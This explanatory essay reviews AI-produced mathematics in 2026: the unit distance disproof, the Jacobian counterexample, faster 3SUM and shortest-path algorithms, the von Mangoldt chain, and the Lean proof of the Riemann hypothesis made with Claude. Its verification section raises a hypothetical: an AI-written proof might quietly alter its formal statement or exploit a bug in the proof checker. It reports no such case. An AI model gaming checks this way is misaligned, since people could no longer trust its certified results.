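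An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the model's proof. Erdős had used more and more primes in a single number system, while the model kept a fixed set of primes and changed the number system.

These systems are number fields, which extend the fractions by adding roots of polynomials. A field's degree measures how much it adds, so adding i alone gives degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime can split into f pairs of mirror-image factors, just as 5 splits into one pair when i is added. There are 2^f ways to take one factor from each pair. Using the kth power of the prime increases the number of choices to (k + 1)^f. The prime can stay at 101 while f grows without limit.

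Larger fields also have two drawbacks. Unique factorisation can fail in them, as it does for numbers of the form a + b√−5, so not every choice produces an actual number. The numbers can also become too thinly spread. Both losses depend on the field's root discriminant. If it stays bounded, adding 1 to f multiplies the losses by at most a fixed factor, and a large enough k outweighs them. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found infinite towers of fields with bounded root discriminants in the 1960s.

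Finally, the proof turns the field into points in the plane. Each number in the field has f versions there, because a root can stand for any of several values, as √2 can stand for 1.414… or −1.414…. The proof keeps the numbers whose versions all lie within a fixed distance of a centre, then plots one version of each. It uses fields in which a step of length 1 in one version has length 1 in all of them. Unless a point is near the edge in at least one version, the step therefore leads to another point in the set.

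The number of points and the average number of unit neighbours both grow exponentially with f. If there were n = 100^f points with 10^f neighbours each, every point would have √n neighbours, and the total number of unit distances would be about n^1.5. Alon and colleagues calculate a much smaller exponent, about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed exponent above 1 is enough to refute the conjecture.

### How new was the idea?

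The idea emerges in the model's written reasoning, which includes the remark that the best arrangements of points might need number fields of enormous degree, and that this was perhaps "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Most of the other ingredients were already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument to find useful numbers in a field, and others had used the towers to construct codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. The new part was using fields of growing degree for a problem in the plane.

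Will Sawin explains that this was hard to see because any one field of the right kind gives Erdős's bound again as you use more and more primes. That calculation gives no reason to think the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from a changing family of fields, but kept their degree bounded. He thought of letting the degree grow, and found the idea "very scary".

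Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. He suspects the full list is fairly short. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Arul Shankar says the result shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". These views are compatible, since a hint can be short and still not occur to anyone for 80 years.

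The proof introduced no new definition, but people reused its method. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), human researchers adapted it within a week to disprove another major conjecture. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) also followed in May. So the disproof, like Erdős's coin-toss argument, gives people a new method to try, something like the loose principles that Gowers finds in combinatorics.

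People also improved the proof. The model had used many primes and had to balance them carefully against the losses from the field, but Sawin noticed that one prime was enough.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It said that if such a map is reversible locally, meaning that different inputs near any starting point give different outputs, then the whole map is reversible. On 20 July, Levent Alpöge announced a map of three variables for which this fails. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Akhil Mathew prompted the question and that work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to the map.

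Anyone can check the example with algebra, since it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). But the formula alone looks like an unlikely coincidence, because more than a thousand coefficients in a related polynomial have to cancel. Tao explained most of it the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new.

His explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) comes from three different pairs, because any of its three factors could be the linear one, so multiplication is not reversible overall. But if we know that the linear factor was x − 1 and the cubic changes slightly, its roots also move only slightly, and the new linear factor must be the one whose root is still near 1. We can therefore recover the pair locally, up to a scaling that one extra equation fixes. The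 method works as long as the linear and quadratic factors share no root.

This gives a map with the right behaviour, but on a curved space with too many dimensions. The remaining step is to find a three-dimensional slice that a polynomial change of coordinates turns into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao finds one and checks it by calculation, but he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works.

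The ideas in this account are old. Tao uses the resultant, a standard expression in the coefficients of two polynomials, to test whether they share a root. The step he can't explain may yet lead to a new concept, but so far the counterexample has become easier to understand without one.

### Two kinds of algorithm

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points (APSP) takes about n³. Computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower these exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Claude discovered. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², so the result matters much more for theory than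 for practice, because many arguments that other problems are hard had relied on those assumptions.

Claude's algorithm counts how many objects pairs of sets have in common. Suppose we have two collections of N sets each, all drawn from the same D objects, and a list of pairs with one set from each collection. Checking a pair directly takes about D steps. Known matrix methods take about one step per pair, but they process all N² possible pairs, including those not on the list. Claude's algorithm modifies a matrix method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, leaving out operations that affect only unlisted pairs. If the list has N²/√D pairs and D is small enough compared with N, the algorithm takes fewer than N² steps.

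Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, starting from other algebraic identities. Coppersmith's method uses an identity by Arnold Schönhage that turned out to have the right pattern of zeros. After Claude's discovery, the two researchers simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out further consequences. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

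People had built the theory behind this result over the previous decades. It consists of reductions, which are methods for turning a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. Researchers had collected them to show that if 3SUM was hard, so was the overlap problem. Once the overlap problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same reductions produced faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems. So the theory was still valid after its main assumptions failed, and it made the AI's algorithm far more useful than it would have been alone.

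On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the networks of lowest total weight that connect a given set of points. Otakar Borůvka studied the problem in 1926. The new algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of possible links, which is the ideal, and it makes no random choices. An earlier algorithm had reached the ideal with random choices, and Bernard Chazelle's algorithm of 2000 came very close without them. Scott Aaronson quotes the three in the November 2026 blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

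*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) and *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) both cited the algorithm before the end of the month. So people noticed it quickly, but it is too early to tell whether they will adopt any concept from it.

### Erdős problem 1196 and the von Mangoldt chain

The clearest sign of new theory comes from the earliest and least famous of these results. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of its members divides another. The primes are an example, and so are the numbers from 51 to 100. Mathematicians measure such a set by adding up 1/(n log n) over all its members n. For the primes, the total is about 1.64. In 1966, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is large, the total can't be much more than 1. Before 2026, the best proven upper bound was about 1.4.

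In April, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to ChatGPT, which proved the conjecture. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that ChatGPT's strategy surprised specialists. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved the limit of 1.4, compared it to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

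Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, turned the proof into a general method. The method starts with a random walk that repeatedly divides a number by one of its prime-power factors. The walk chooses each power of a prime p with probability log p divided by the log of the current number. From 12, it divides by 2 or by 4 with probability log 2/log 12 each, or about 28%, and by 3 with probability log 3/log 12, or about 44%. These probabilities add up to 100% because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, so log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The weights log p are values of the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes, so Alexeev and colleagues call the walk the von Mangoldt downward chain.

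Running the walk in reverse gives a random chain that climbs from 1, in which each number divides the next. For large n, the chance that the chain ever visits n is very close to 1/(n log n), the same weight as before. The chain can visit a primitive set at most once, because for any two numbers on the chain, one divides the other. The chances of visiting each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. If all the members are large, their weights can add up to only slightly more than 1, as the conjecture states.

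The same method proves a second conjecture from 1966 about long chains of divisors. It also gives a shorter proof of Erdős's conjecture, first proved by Lichtman, that no primitive set has a larger total than the primes. It settles a corrected version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had seen as a unifying statement for the whole subject. Many earlier arguments can now be seen to have used a chain that always divides by the largest prime factor, going for example from 12 to 4, 2 and 1. A version of problem 1196 suited to that chain is false, which helps to explain why people had got stuck.

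These definitions and results make up a small theory, and others have begun to extend it. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer another of Erdős's questions. Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky pointed out versions for polynomials and for rearrangements.

It is harder to say who invented the concept. A model produced the first proof of problem 1196 without human help, and Alexeev and colleagues say its output suggested their method. According to Castelvecchi, earlier attempts began by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability. The model did not, and Tao says its proof contained the link to probability only implicitly. People made the link explicit, named the chain and wrote the general definitions. Alexeev and colleagues also list the downward chain among the main human contributions to their proof about the primes.

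By early December, there was no clear case of mathematicians taking up a definition that a language model had written. The von Mangoldt chain comes closest. It resembles the hypercube decomposition of 2021, which people defined after a neural network's results suggested where to look, but this time the AI supplied a complete proof. The hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October may contain other candidates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, complains that these came with little explanation of their central ideas, so it could take people a long time to find any.

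### Two doubts from August

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an essay published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site in August 2026, argued that no AI had developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. It sorted the results so far into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It used the unit distance disproof to illustrate the second category, though the disproof belongs to both.

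The later algorithms don't refute this. The 3SUM algorithm is a positive result, but it came from modifying a known method. The von Mangoldt chain is a better objection, and it already existed when the essay appeared. Whether it counts depends on how strictly one reads "substantial" and how much credit the model deserves for definitions that people wrote.

On 12 August, Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) that nearly all the most famous problems language models had solved were solved by examples or counterexamples. He doubts that models have a special talent for statements of the form "there exists", because almost every proof requires finding something, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work. He thinks models do well on these problems because many examples can be found by trying a huge number of fairly standard ideas, and models are fast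 and know a great deal. He thinks people are still better at sensing whether an approach is making progress, which lets them abandon most of the possibilities early.

That pattern now holds only partly. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is not a counterexample, because it established a claim about infinitely many numbers. The algorithms are less of an exception than they seem. Gowers calls something a counterexample if its existence disproves what people had good reason to believe, and the 3SUM algorithm did that. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September also fits the pattern, since it constructs a fluid flow that breaks down.

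Gowers also said that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that models had got past this limitation. The problem resembles the card game Set, in which each of the 81 cards has four features and each feature can take three values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. A collection with no set in it can have at most 20 cards. With n features there are 3^n cards, and before 2016 the best upper limit on the size of such a collection was only a little lower than 3^n/n. The new proof lowered it to about 2.756^n. It used a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and a flurry of further work followed.

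None of the five results clearly passes. The unit distance disproof quickly led to follow-up work, but Gowers had already judged its hints to be short. The 3SUM algorithm barely improved the exponent and used an approach that experts had tried. Problem 1196 comes closer because its method was simple, surprising and useful elsewhere, though the problem was less prominent. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that people will also argue about whether any future candidate's method was already in the training data.

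Passing the test would still not show that a machine can build theories, because a surprising proof need not contain a new definition. Tao rewrote the cap-set proof soon after it appeared, for example, and the concept that others now reuse, slice rank, came from his rewriting. Something similar happened with the von Mangoldt chain. If definitions often come from people who rework a proof after it appears, it is not surprising that the models' first drafts contain so few.

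The results also depend on how the problems were chosen. Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous AI results have come from running models through whole lists of open problems. Such a search will succeed first on the problems that need no new theory. In Litt's field, arithmetic geometry, he thinks well-known problems usually need new theory, and in May he saw little effect from AI there. The results are therefore better evidence of what models can do without new theory than of whether they could build one.

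### Forecasts of machine-made definitions

Klainerman reports that Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, ended his lecture at the International Congress in July by predicting that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and "insightful definitions" as well as proofs. Gowers had earlier written, in a footnote to his comments on the unit distance proof, that AI would probably soon reach a high level at building theories and formulating definitions.

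Klainerman calls Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible, partly because of their effect on young mathematicians. He mainly argues that proving theorems is not the central purpose of mathematics. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Évariste Galois then explained which equations have such a formula, using the group of symmetries of their solutions. Klainerman says people have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's concepts spread throughout mathematics. On this view, an AI could settle every famous conjecture without developing new concepts as Galois did.

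The example shows why theory matters, but not why machines couldn't produce it. To argue that they couldn't, Klainerman relies on the claim that models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to a new concept. Gowers sees the same difficulty in learning to judge whether an approach is promising, but he adds that human mathematicians don't learn much of this from papers either. They learn it by doing research. Models now do a great deal of research too, but someone would still have to find a way to reward them for good definitions.

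*On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (Runge, 2026) takes a position between these two. Runge proposes a shared "Mathematical Universal Machine", run by mathematicians, which would gradually fill in whatever is accessible from known ideas. He calls this convexification, after the geometric operation of adding all the points that lie between given points. The machine would find new theorems, connections and some new definitions, but Runge suggests that unexpected definitions and viewpoints may lie outside the region it fills. When people found one, they would add it to the machine, which could then fill in a larger region.

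Nobody has defined what it means for one idea to lie "between" others, and almost any definition will look accessible once someone has explained where it came from. In hindsight, for example, the von Mangoldt chain lies between a well-known function and the theory of random walks, but specialists had missed it since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935.

In Runge's more exact version, a machine's horizon is the set of statements that it can prove with at least a given probability, using a fixed amount of computing. A definition can't belong to the horizon, because it isn't something to prove. But mathematicians could give the machine a new definition and measure how much the horizon changes, or how much less computing the same proofs need. The result would depend on which statements they tested, and it would measure the definition's value to the machine, which may differ from its value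 to people.

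## What does the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis contain, and who understands it?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. Computers have checked every step, but by early December nobody had explained the whole argument, and Alpöge said he had not mastered large parts of it. People do know the argument's plan and have begun to shorten the code and write guides to it.

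### What the hypothesis says

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …. One of its values is the ζ(3) in the Ramanujan Machine group's work. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains Euler's discovery that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime:

1/(1 − 2^−s) × 1/(1 − 3^−s) × 1/(1 − 5^−s) × …

The factor for 2 equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/4^s + …, with one term for each power of 2, and the factor for 3 does the same for the powers of 3. Multiplying all the factors gives the term 1/n^s exactly once for each positive whole number n, because n has only one factorisation into primes. Their sum is ζ(s), so mathematicians can learn about primes by studying ζ.

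The sum settles on a value only when the real part of s is above 1, but there is one natural way to extend ζ to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, so they lie on a vertical line in the complex plane called the critical line. One of them is about 0.5 + 14.13i.

The zeros matter because each one adds a wave to the distribution of the primes. If every power of a prime p has weight log p, as in the von Mangoldt chain, the weights of all the prime powers up to x add up to roughly x. For x = 100, the sum is about 94.05. A zero with real part b adds a wave to the error, which is the difference between the sum and x, and the wave's height grows like x^b. When x is a trillion, x^(1/2) is a million, but x^(3/4) is a billion. If all the zeros are on the critical line, where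 b = 1/2, the error stays as small as possible.

Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which give similar information about primes in regular sequences, such as those that end in 7. People call this extension the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but some use that name for a much wider claim. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, notes that the proof does not cover Dedekind zeta functions or automorphic L-functions.

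### How Alpöge and Claude found it

Alpöge is a number theorist at Anthropic. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that his timeline for the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November. He had a general approach in mind, and he and Claude worked on it through many attempts. Near the end, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

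A written version that Alpöge drafted with Claude was more than 250,000 pages long. He thought it was unreadable and released only the Lean code, in 175,187 files with almost no comments. Maier reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom was more surprised by the written version's length than by the claim.

### What the checks certify

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement rather than a quietly altered one, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in the proof's favour within about a day.

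A human reader is needed only to check what the formal statements mean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that someone has to read, and shows how much can depend on one of them. Mathematically, ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere. Lean treats 1/0 as 0, which gives Mathlib's ζ a meaningless value of about −0.977 at 1. Had that value been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero off the critical line, and an early version of the formal statement would have been false because of this convention. Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis now excludes the point 1. That definition predates the proof, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have adjusted it to suit themselves. They wrote the statements about Dirichlet L-functions themselves, so people had to read those afresh.

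Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the machine checks. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that Lean's kernel accepted each one. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also exported the whole proof as a file of about 62 gigabytes and ran independently written checkers on it, one of which, nanoda, took 28 minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on other machines and reports the same result in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

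Independent checkers could still share a mistake about Lean's underlying logic. This was a concern in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Breitner had just written con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can never accept a false statement. The release version could not check the Riemann proof because it did not support one kind of definition in the code. A newer version accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the proof in just over three minutes.

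These checks leave almost no doubt that the theorem is true, but they don't show why. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### The plan

The clearest outline is in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. The proof bounds a sum over primes from above, uses the bound to rule out zeros on one side of the critical line, and then uses a symmetry to rule them out on the other side.

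The sum is a variation on the one above. Each power n of a prime p, up to x, adds log p × (x/n − 1). For x = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is 9.11. The formula x log x − (1 + γ)x, where γ is a constant of about 0.577, predicts the total. For x = 10 it gives 7.25, which is 1.86 less than the actual total. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for any x above 10 this difference stays within about 0.047 × √x of 1.84.

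The proof builds families of related functions, each with its own difference, and adds these differences together with positive weights, rather than bounding the difference for ζ alone. It then shows that the combined difference is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x in certain windows, where ε can be as small as one likes. Each window runs from some number Y to Y^(3/2), for example from 10^12 to 10^18, and there are windows beyond any given number. This one-sided bound limits how far the combined difference can rise but not how far it can fall.

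A limit on rises is enough because waves go up as well as down. Suppose 100 numbers have an average of 0 and none is greater than 1. The positive ones add up to at most 100, so the negative ones add up to at least −100, and the average distance from 0 is at most 2. In roughly the same way, a combination of waves that averages zero can't have large drops without large rises.

If ζ had a zero with real part 0.51, that zero would contribute a wave whose height grows like x^0.51. With ε = 0.0005, the ceiling is x^0.5045, and the wave would rise far above it in a late enough window. Other functions in the family might have the same zero, but the weights are positive, so their waves would add to this one instead of cancelling it. The same argument works for any real part above 1/2. The actual proof uses a Mellin transform, a standard tool for separating waves of this kind.

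The last step is short. The zeros of ζ with real part between 0 and 1 are symmetric about the critical line, so a zero with real part 0.3 would come with one with real part 0.7. Since there are no zeros to the right of the critical line, there are none in the strip to its left.

Mathematicians understood the second and third steps long ago. Naskręcki's project had Lean check separately that the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, which confirms that all the new difficulty is in proving the bound.

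### Multiplicity and the chain of theta lifts

Alpöge says the proof of the bound descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about curves over finite number systems. For the curve y² + y = x³ − x², the Riemann hypothesis is the fact that α and β in the earlier point-counting formula both have size √2. In general, the number of points on a curve over a system with q members differs from q + 1 by at most a fixed multiple of √q.

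Stepanov's idea was to construct a polynomial that has each point to be counted as a root many times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats. If each root occurs m times (its multiplicity), there are at most D/m different roots. For example, (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ has degree 6 but only two different roots.

A higher multiplicity makes the polynomial harder to construct, so m has a best value. In simple cases, D/m equals the expected number of points plus two errors, one of about m and the other of about q/m, ignoring constant factors. For q = 10,000:

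| Multiplicity m | Error from m | Error from q/m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

The best choice is about √q, which is also what makes the final error about √q.

This argument did not carry over to ordinary whole numbers, where multiplicity has no obvious meaning. Mathematicians test for a repeated root of a polynomial by differentiating. For example, (x − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at 2, but a whole number such as 12 has no derivative to test.

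Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using theta lifts instead. The simplest theta function is 1 + 2x + 2x⁴ + 2x⁹ + …, in which the exponents are the square numbers. When this function is multiplied by itself, the coefficient of xⁿ is the number of ways to write n as a sum of two squares. The coefficient of x^65 is 16, which matches the 16 steps of length √65 in Erdős's grid. Theta functions also have many hidden symmetries. A theta lift starts with a highly symmetric function that belongs to one group, multiplies it by a theta function with two sets of variables, and averages over one of the sets. The result is a symmetric function that belongs to a different group.

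Lifts can be chained, with the result of one becoming the input to the next. Claude proposed a chain in which each lift plays the role of one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over prime powers up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to astonish other number theorists. But the length is not arbitrary, since √q was also the best multiplicity in Stepanov's argument. A readable account would have to show whether the same balance between two errors explains the length here.

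The proof needs a lot of supporting mathematics. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early look, it appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. Mathlib lacked much of this mathematics, so the code had to build the missing parts first. By one analysis of the files, the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the total.

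### New theory, new method or new use of old theory?

Before November, many mathematicians expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas. The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he compares it with four other proofs in Lean, including those of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. He divided mathematics into 35 fields and assigned each file to one. The Riemann proof's steps are spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of its links join steps in different fields, both the highest of the five proofs.

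Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the map was generated automatically. The map also partly reflects what Mathlib lacked, because a proof that has to build its own background will touch more fields than one that imports everything from Mathlib.

He also likens Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Christina Pagel disagrees, arguing in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that these problems cannot be solved by brute force, and that AI systems work more like a research team, proposing a strategy and dividing it into smaller claims. Her description seems closer in this case. Alpöge and Claude settled early on an analogy with Stepanov's argument, and the search, though enormous, followed it.

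From what people know so far, the proof appears to be a new method built from existing theories. Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument were both well known, but using one to do what the other does is new. This is a new connection between areas, one of the two things mathematicians had predicted.

Later work could change this assessment. If someone defines multiplicity for whole numbers in general, proves basic theorems about it and shows that Claude's chain is one example, the proof will have led to a new theory. If people use long chains of lifts to prove something else, that will show the method is more than a trick for one problem. The L-functions that the proof leaves out are the obvious place to try. If someone finds a short proof without the chain, the original will look more like an elaborate use of things people already knew.

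People tidying the code already have to choose definitions. One choice concerns "places", the different ways of measuring the size of a fraction. The usual absolute value is one place, and each prime p gives another, by which a number is small if a high power of p divides it. In *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026), Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, describes a disagreement about how the library should treat the usual absolute value. He says the Lean community was about to follow historical precedent, and that other mathematicians might object. Lean will accept either choice, so people are doing this part of the theory-building.

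### Making the proof shorter

The community first tried to shorten the proof by removing code that nothing else used. One project estimated that this could save only about 8%, and its shortened version never compiled. A larger effort had cut the total from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million by 26 November.

By then Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, had posted a far shorter version, produced with colleagues and with Claude, which wrote all of the code and documentation. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, gives the sizes of his two editions.

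| Version | Lines of code | All lines, with comments and blanks | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | about 15 million | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 | 478,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while an ordinary computer can compile the new, compact version in one or two. Both prove the same five theorems. Rubinstein ran the compact version through six kernels, and all of them accepted it. The new editions use a later version of Mathlib, and Sutherland has said that nobody has formally proved the two versions' definitions equivalent, though the top-level ones are the same.

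Sernau said he could not reveal much about how he did it. In the statement that Jay quotes, he describes expanding the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looking for simplifications in it, and then putting the definitions back. This let him make simplifications that involved more than one file. Suppose, for example, that one file defines h(x) as 2x + 6, another defines g(y) as y/2 − 3, and the proof elsewhere applies h and then g. Someone reading one file at a time would not notice that the two steps cancel. Expanding both definitions gives (2x + 6)/2 − 3, which equals x, so both steps can be removed.

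Some parts needed entirely different arguments, not just expansion. Sernau says, for example, that he removed everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, a statement in algebraic number theory. The short editions therefore differ from the original in their mathematics as well as their presentation.

The readable edition has 300,000 lines of code, about four times the compact edition's 76,000, not counting comments. Claude wrote the compact edition to be as short as possible and the readable one to have a clearer structure, which took far more code. The shortest version of this proof is therefore not the best one for readers, and the number of lines is a poor guide to how close people are to understanding it.

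Jay's hopeful estimate is that the compact edition's 76,000 lines should correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages, if the original's 15 million lines correspond to 250,000. The same ratio gives about 5,000 pages for the readable edition, roughly the planned length of the rewritten classification of finite simple groups. Both figures are crude because a line of tightly packed code may need more explanation than a line of the original.

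It is unclear how much shorter the proof can get. Dehaye found that the readable edition hardly changed in its first two days, although contributors made more than 2,000 edits. It still had about 480,000 lines, and the number of declarations that the main theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. He thinks the effort is stuck until someone has a bigger idea. But two days is a short time to judge by, and Dehaye had been working on a rival approach. Jay also mentions an independent programmer who, when Sernau's version appeared, had covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using a single agent and a $100 ChatGPT subscription.

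### Who can explain it?

Alpöge has said that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Experts learned little from his short announcement. One told Quanta Magazine that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

Some mathematicians thought Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the *New York Times* that releasing a proof without fully understanding it was "frankly completely outrageous". The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He says Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, whereas now the proof and the understanding can arrive separately. He compares the proof to a book that Alpöge found in a library, although he later agreed with a critic that this gives Alpöge too little credit. He concludes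 that "the work on RH can begin".

A second proof, announced the same day, is a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and Ravi Vakil posted. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models had reported problems in it within hours. Masullo can presumably explain his argument, but unlike the AI proof, it has not been certified as correct.

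Rubinstein wrote the most detailed guide so far to Alpöge's proof, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide covers only ζ and tries to use the language of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the one-sided bound and works through the simplest case in full. It reduces the bound, which is the hard part of the proof, to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so readers won't learn from it why the bound holds.

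Naskręcki's atlas covers the same material more briefly. It divides the argument into 14 components and links them to 107 places in the code. Others have tried to match the steps in Alpöge's timeline to groups of files, but the map of the files describes one such attempt as a single reader's interpretation.

Number theorists have also begun to give talks about the proof. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians came to hear Jack Thorne, an expert on the Langlands programme, speak about it in Cambridge. Plus Maths published *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* three days later. By the tests of understanding described earlier, people have made the most progress on explaining the plan. They are much further from being able to say what each hypothesis is for or extend the argument without a machine.

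### From digested to undigested

On the day of the release, Tao listed three new results in order of how well people had digested them. All three involved Alpöge and a great deal of AI. The best digested was about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had shown that the flow of such a fluid can break down in a finite time with no outside force, and had written both a proof that people can read and a Lean version.

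Next came a similar result by Alpöge and Buckmaster for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. It had a paper that people could technically read, and the strategy was broadly clear: compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. But Tao thought it still needed a properly written proof. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Tao expected that people would need some time to understand it, but noted that there was at least a human author to ask.

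Sernau's editions and the guides have since added documentation and an outline to the Riemann proof, moving it a little way along this range. It still has no paper and remains well behind the Navier–Stokes result, whose readers could follow the strategy from the start.

Pagel thinks the code almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, and perhaps new techniques, but that "no one knows where or what". She calls this the extraction problem. She finds the truth of the hypothesis almost the least interesting part of the story, since hardly anyone doubted it.

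No one can test her claim until someone finds such a connection. The chain of theta lifts is one good candidate, and people know about it only because Alpöge pointed it out. The search may be easier because most of the code rebuilds known theories, and the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the 17 million lines. But that is still more than a million lines, and there could also be a new idea in the way Claude proved an old result.

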